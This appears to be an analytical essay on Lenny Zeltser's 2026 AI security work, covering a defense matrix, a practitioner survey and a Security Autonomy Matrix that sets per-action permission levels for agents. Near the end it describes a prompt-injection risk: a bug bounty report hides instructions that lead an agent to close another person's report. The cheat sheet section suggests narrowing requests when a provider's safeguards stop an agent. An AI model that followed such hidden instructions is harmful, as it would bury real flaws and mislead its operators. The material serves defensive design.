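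*Reverse Engineering Linux Distro REMnux Marks 15 Years With Major v8 Release*, from the independent Linux news site It's FOSS, covers the MCP server as one of the main additions in version 8. But the article points to Zeltser's own demonstrations and doesn't report a separate test.

A more recent example from a security blog is Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (25 November 2026), a malware analysis that Claude produced while working as an agent on a REMnux machine. The malware was a remote-control program that seemed to be designed for an AI to operate. The tools listed include capa but not Zeltser's MCP server, so this is evidence that people use agents with REMnux, though not necessarily with his server.

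Zeltser acknowledges that an agent can run the same tools from an ordinary command line. But the agent then has to choose the tools, remember their options and read their raw output, which he says costs more and leads to more mistakes. That seems likely, but these drawbacks may shrink as models learn more about the tools.

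## The zeltser.com blog and how it turned to AI

Zeltser's blog at zeltser.com covers malware analysis, security leadership, security products and writing. He was already announcing his projects there in 2011, when version 3 of REMnux came out. The posts are practical, and many include a download, such as a template or a one-page checklist. He writes headings as full sentences, such as "Every grant expires", as his writing course advises.

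Nine of the ten articles that Zeltser published in his feed from 18 June to 3 November 2026 include AI. Even his template for malware analysis reports comes with an MCP server that lets a reader's AI agent help write the report. The one article without AI is about Club 338, a long-gone bar in his part of Brooklyn, whose hand-painted sign reappeared when a puppet theater took down its own.

Zeltser doesn't explain in these articles why he turned to AI, but the order of his work gives a rough idea of how it happened. He says that as a CISO he favored adopting AI practically and responsibly. He then gave malware analysts a way to use AI agents with version 8 of REMnux. By May 2026 he was advising other security leaders on how to defend AI systems, and most of his summer articles were for them. The stages overlap, since he wrote for analysts again in September. He had probably left Axonius by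 late April, so he may also have had more time to write.

Zeltser's *Articles on Artificial Intelligence* lists a piece on cyber deception as his newest in mid-November. Deception means planting fake accounts or files that reveal an intruder who touches them. He notes that AI has renewed interest in the idea but doubts that it will become mainstream this time either.

### The AI Defense Matrix and the product market

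*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Sounil Yu, presents a grid for finding gaps in how an organization protects its AI. Yu created the older Cyber Defense Matrix, which Zeltser had used as a new CISO. One side of the new grid lists eight kinds of AI asset, including models, training data, AI-generated code and agent identities (the accounts and credentials that agents act with). The other side lists the six functions of the current NIST framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A security team marks each of the 48 cells as covered, partly covered or absent.

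An asset gets a row only if defending it requires AI-specific methods. AI-generated code qualifies because models sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. Zeltser and Yu argue that ordinary code scanners miss such problems. They leave out employees' use of AI tools because they think existing defenses can handle it.

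They also keep a catalog of products and the cells each one covers. In *What 239 Products Reveal About the Shape of AI Security*, Zeltser reports that almost half the products cover the same cell, protecting "runtime AI data", which means the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that a model works from. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help respond to an attack on an AI asset, and two help with recovery. He explains this with Yu's argument that identifying and protecting assets depend more on technology, while response and recovery depend more on people.

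That is plausible, but some cells were always likely to be empty. For a few kinds of response and recovery, Zeltser and Yu recommend generic methods in their grid, such as "generic platform restore" for the machines that run AI. A company can do that with tools it already owns, so an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean that anyone needs an AI product there.

In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser uses the catalog to suggest questions for buyers. If a product filters a model's inputs and outputs, he suggests asking which prompts leave the company and what happens to the AI application when the vendor's service goes down. If it manages agents' credentials, he suggests asking how quickly the buyer can revoke them and what happens to work the agent has delegated. Vendors also stretch their claims, and about a third of the coverage in the catalog is for things a product supports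 rather than its central purpose, so he recommends asking what the vendor originally built it to do. Larger companies have bought more than one in ten of the products, which makes the terms of a future sale worth checking too.

Zeltser also uses AI to study vendors. For his free site Cyber Company Profiles, AI gathers public information on hundreds of security companies, answers a fixed list of questions and scores the answers. He built the site partly because generic AI assistants give different answers on each run. Fixed questions make the profiles easier to compare, but he acknowledges the AI can still misunderstand a source.

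### What 300 security professionals reported

*Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* invited readers in July 2026 to take an anonymous ten-question survey by Zeltser and Yu and to pass it to a peer. Anyone who worked on securing AI could answer, whatever their job title. eNewsPF, a local news site, carried a press release about the survey. More than 300 people responded, and Zeltser and Yu published the results in September as the AI Security Decisions Report.

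Respondents most often secured AI with existing general-purpose tools and processes, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and specialized AI security products. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that the low ranking of specialized products surprised him, given how many there are. An earlier survey of 300 US security leaders by Pentera, which sells security testing, also found companies relying on controls not designed for AI, according to The Hacker News' *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (2026). Pentera treats this reliance as a failing, while Zeltser thinks it makes sense to start with existing tools, as long as someone checks what they miss.

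The most likely gaps concern AI agents. Respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for runtime data, agent identities and the software that connects a model to its tools. They also worried most about runtime data and agent identities.

AI-generated code, by contrast, was the asset that respondents most often reported having, but almost no one named it as their main worry. Fewer than half of their organizations had a dedicated control for it. Zeltser acknowledges that their usual code scanners may be enough, since "code is code". He is more concerned about employees outside engineering who now build small applications by describing them to an AI, because their code may never pass through the company's scanners. He suggests finding these applications first, then building checks for risky components and exposed passwords into the platforms that employees use to make them.

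The CISO or central security leadership had the main responsibility for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organizations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared that responsibility with nobody in the lead, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't settled who was responsible. Respondents in that last group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated AI controls as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser concludes that many of these organizations haven't made a deliberate decision about AI security, and advises them to start by choosing who will make such decisions.

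The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. One in eight of just over 300 people is about 40, so the comparison could change a lot if a few of them had answered differently. Company size might also explain the difference, because a small firm may lack both a clear owner and the money for dedicated controls.

The respondents chose to take part, and people who follow Zeltser or Yu probably think about AI security more than most, so the results are a poor estimate of what companies in general do. Answers can also depend on the respondent's role. In its own 2026 AI survey, SANS asked security leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk management program. The survey is more useful for showing which problems interested professionals have in common. Zeltser and Yu published the questions and data, so others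 can check the findings.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's most detailed work on AI is about how much an agent should be allowed to do. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (24 August 2026), he proposes a table in which a security team records the authority it gives its agents. One of his examples is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. Reading the mail changes nothing, but the agent could permanently delete a legitimate message by mistake. He therefore sets a separate level of authority for each kind of action, rather than one for the whole agent.

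| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does all the work |
| L1 | Advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts |
| L2 | Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action |
| L3 | Conditional | The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person checks afterwards |

Zeltser considers the step from L2 to L3 the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer has to wait for approval each time.

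He sorts actions into five kinds:

- **Read:** looking at data, such as logs or mailboxes. A mistake changes nothing, though broad access can expose sensitive information.
- **Write:** making a change that the agent can reverse in the same system, such as disabling an account.
- **Send:** communicating with anyone outside the team. No one can unsend a message.
- **Spend:** committing money, credits or computing capacity, possibly before anyone looks.
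- **Delete:** removing something that comes back only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

Zeltser classifies cutting a computer off from the network as a Write, because the agent can reconnect it. Quarantining a suspicious file sounds milder but is a Delete, because the file can be restored only while the saved copy exists. A backup doesn't change the category. Otherwise, a team could relabel a dangerous action as safe by adding a backup, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed. A backup can justify a higher level, though. The phishing agent could move messages to a recoverable quarantine on its own, and the team would still record this as a Delete.

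For each workflow, the team records five decisions: the level for each kind of action, who is accountable, the points where someone approves or reverses what the agent does, the remaining risk and its safeguard, and the conditions for reopening the decision, including an expiration date.

### The firewall example

One of Zeltser's sample rows, which uses invented values, covers old firewall rules that nobody seems to need. An agent looks for such rules once a month and may read whatever it needs (Read L4). It may turn off any rule unused for 90 days (Write L3). An engineer must approve each permanent removal (Delete L2), and the network security lead is accountable for the workflow.

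The last two levels differ in whether the action can be reversed. If the agent turns off a rule that an application depends on, the application may break, but someone can turn the rule back on. If the agent permanently deletes the rule, someone has to recreate it. Zeltser also considers how much damage a mistake could do before anyone can undo it, so even a reversible action may need approval. Turning off a rule in a test lab might inconvenience a few engineers, while doing so on a live system might affect customers.

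The levels can change with the agent's record. The first outage traced to the cleanup is a reason to return Write to L2. After two quarters without an outage or an incorrect deletion, Delete can rise to L3 if the accountable person agrees. A major change to the AI model reopens the decision, because the agent earned its authority under the old model. All permissions expire after six months. Any above L2 then drop to L2 until someone renews them, so a person has to approve even the agent's reads. Zeltser wants this to be annoying enough that people don't put off the renewal.

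Two quarters may be too short for this job, though, because some firewall rules are needed only once a year, such as for a year-end accounting process. A rule like that looks unused after 90 days, and six months can pass before anyone misses it. By then the agent may have earned permission to delete similar rules without asking.

The levels are also difficult to enforce. If a team writes "Delete L2" in a table, the software has to hold each deletion for approval while letting other actions through, and Zeltser acknowledges that few products can do this. If neither the software nor a manual check can enforce a level, he advises choosing a lower one.

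In a later revision, Zeltser added a rule for chains of actions. For example, if an agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval but plans to isolate six, it must get approval before isolating any of them. If it discovers the sixth only after isolating five, it must ask then. Without such a rule, an agent could take a series of individually permitted steps that nobody would have approved together.

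### Where the idea came from, and whether it works

Zeltser acknowledges that he took the levels from the SAE scale for self-driving cars, and that several others had already applied similar scales to AI agents. He also credits a 2000 proposal by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues to set automation levels separately for different functions, and Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, under which small, reversible actions are approved in advance so that an agent can take them at machine speed.

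The closest match to Zeltser's five kinds of action is in Huang's (2025) *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which extends a scheme from Amazon Web Services. The original *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI systems into four groups by how much they can do and how closely people oversee them. Zeltser credits Huang's version with separating reading from writing. He claims only the full set of five action types and the five-part record as new, and asks readers to tell him about earlier work he missed.

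The matrix is well organized, but no one appears to have published a test or a criticism of it. Eight people reviewed it, three of them from the SANS Institute, where Zeltser teaches. He suggests measures teams could use to judge it, such as how often permissions expire without a review and how often the software's settings differ from the table, but he gives no results from a real organization to show that it works.

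Zeltser compares an agent to a medical resident, who earns the right to work unsupervised by performing well under supervision. The comparison assumes that good performance under supervision predicts good performance without it, which would be worth testing. In a shorter version on the SANS Institute's site, Zeltser suggests reducing the phishing agent's autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. This rule works if mistakes are fairly frequent and someone notices them. A quarter without mistakes is much weaker evidence about rare, serious failures, or about how the agent will behave once nobody is approving each action.

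### The cheat sheet for analysts

In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, his one-page cheat sheet of 24 September, Zeltser divides malware analysis between the analyst and an AI agent in a similar way. In agent-led work, the agent plans the analysis, runs the tools and interprets the output. In analyst-led work, the analyst plans the analysis and shares the other two tasks with the agent. In both cases, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions.

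Zeltser would give the agent tasks such as producing first-pass findings, explaining code, and drafting detection rules and reports. The agent can also write scripts that decode hidden text or extract details from long logs. An analyst can read and rerun a script, which is harder to do with an agent's reasoning.

Much of the analyst's job is asking good questions. Zeltser recommends narrow ones, such as what a particular function does, because the answers are easier to check. He also advises describing the file in neutral terms and hiding earlier reports from the agent, since it may adopt their conclusions. If an AI provider's safeguards stop the agent partway through, he suggests trying again, narrowing the request or joining the provider's program for researchers.

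The cheat sheet tells analysts to confirm each important claim with another method. For example, an agent may report that a program contacts a web address only because the address appears in the file, or even in the help text of an analysis tool. The analyst can read the code to check whether the program can use the address, or run the program in a lab to see whether it connects, though malware sometimes stays dormant there. Because these methods miss different things, agreement between them is stronger evidence than getting the same answer from the agent twice.

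Zeltser expects some of the agent's conclusions to sound right but be wrong, so he wants analysts to learn the basics, including assembly language (a readable form of the instructions a processor runs).

### The risks he writes about

In these articles, Zeltser is mostly concerned with agents that make mistakes, attackers who hijack them, and organizations that lose track of what they've allowed. He tells teams to record downtime, exposed data, financial loss and regulatory obligations as harms. He wants companies to give agents more authority as they earn it, provided someone is accountable and can take it back. He mentions regulation mainly as a reason a team might have to revisit its decisions. These articles don't cover whether advanced AI could escape human control or how governments should regulate it.

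Hijacking is the hardest of these risks for Zeltser's approach to handle, because an agent with a perfect record can still follow a hidden instruction. He has a separate rule that when agents read material from outsiders, any action that would be damaging or hard to reverse should need a person's approval, or at least have tighter limits.

His sample for a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, shows how difficult the judgment can be. The agent reads reports from strangers and is allowed to close exact duplicates by itself, but a report could contain hidden instructions to close someone else's. He presumably allows the agent to close duplicates because reports are easy to reopen, but someone has to notice the mistake first. His safeguard is a weekly check of some of the closed reports, so a real security flaw could go unseen for a week or more.
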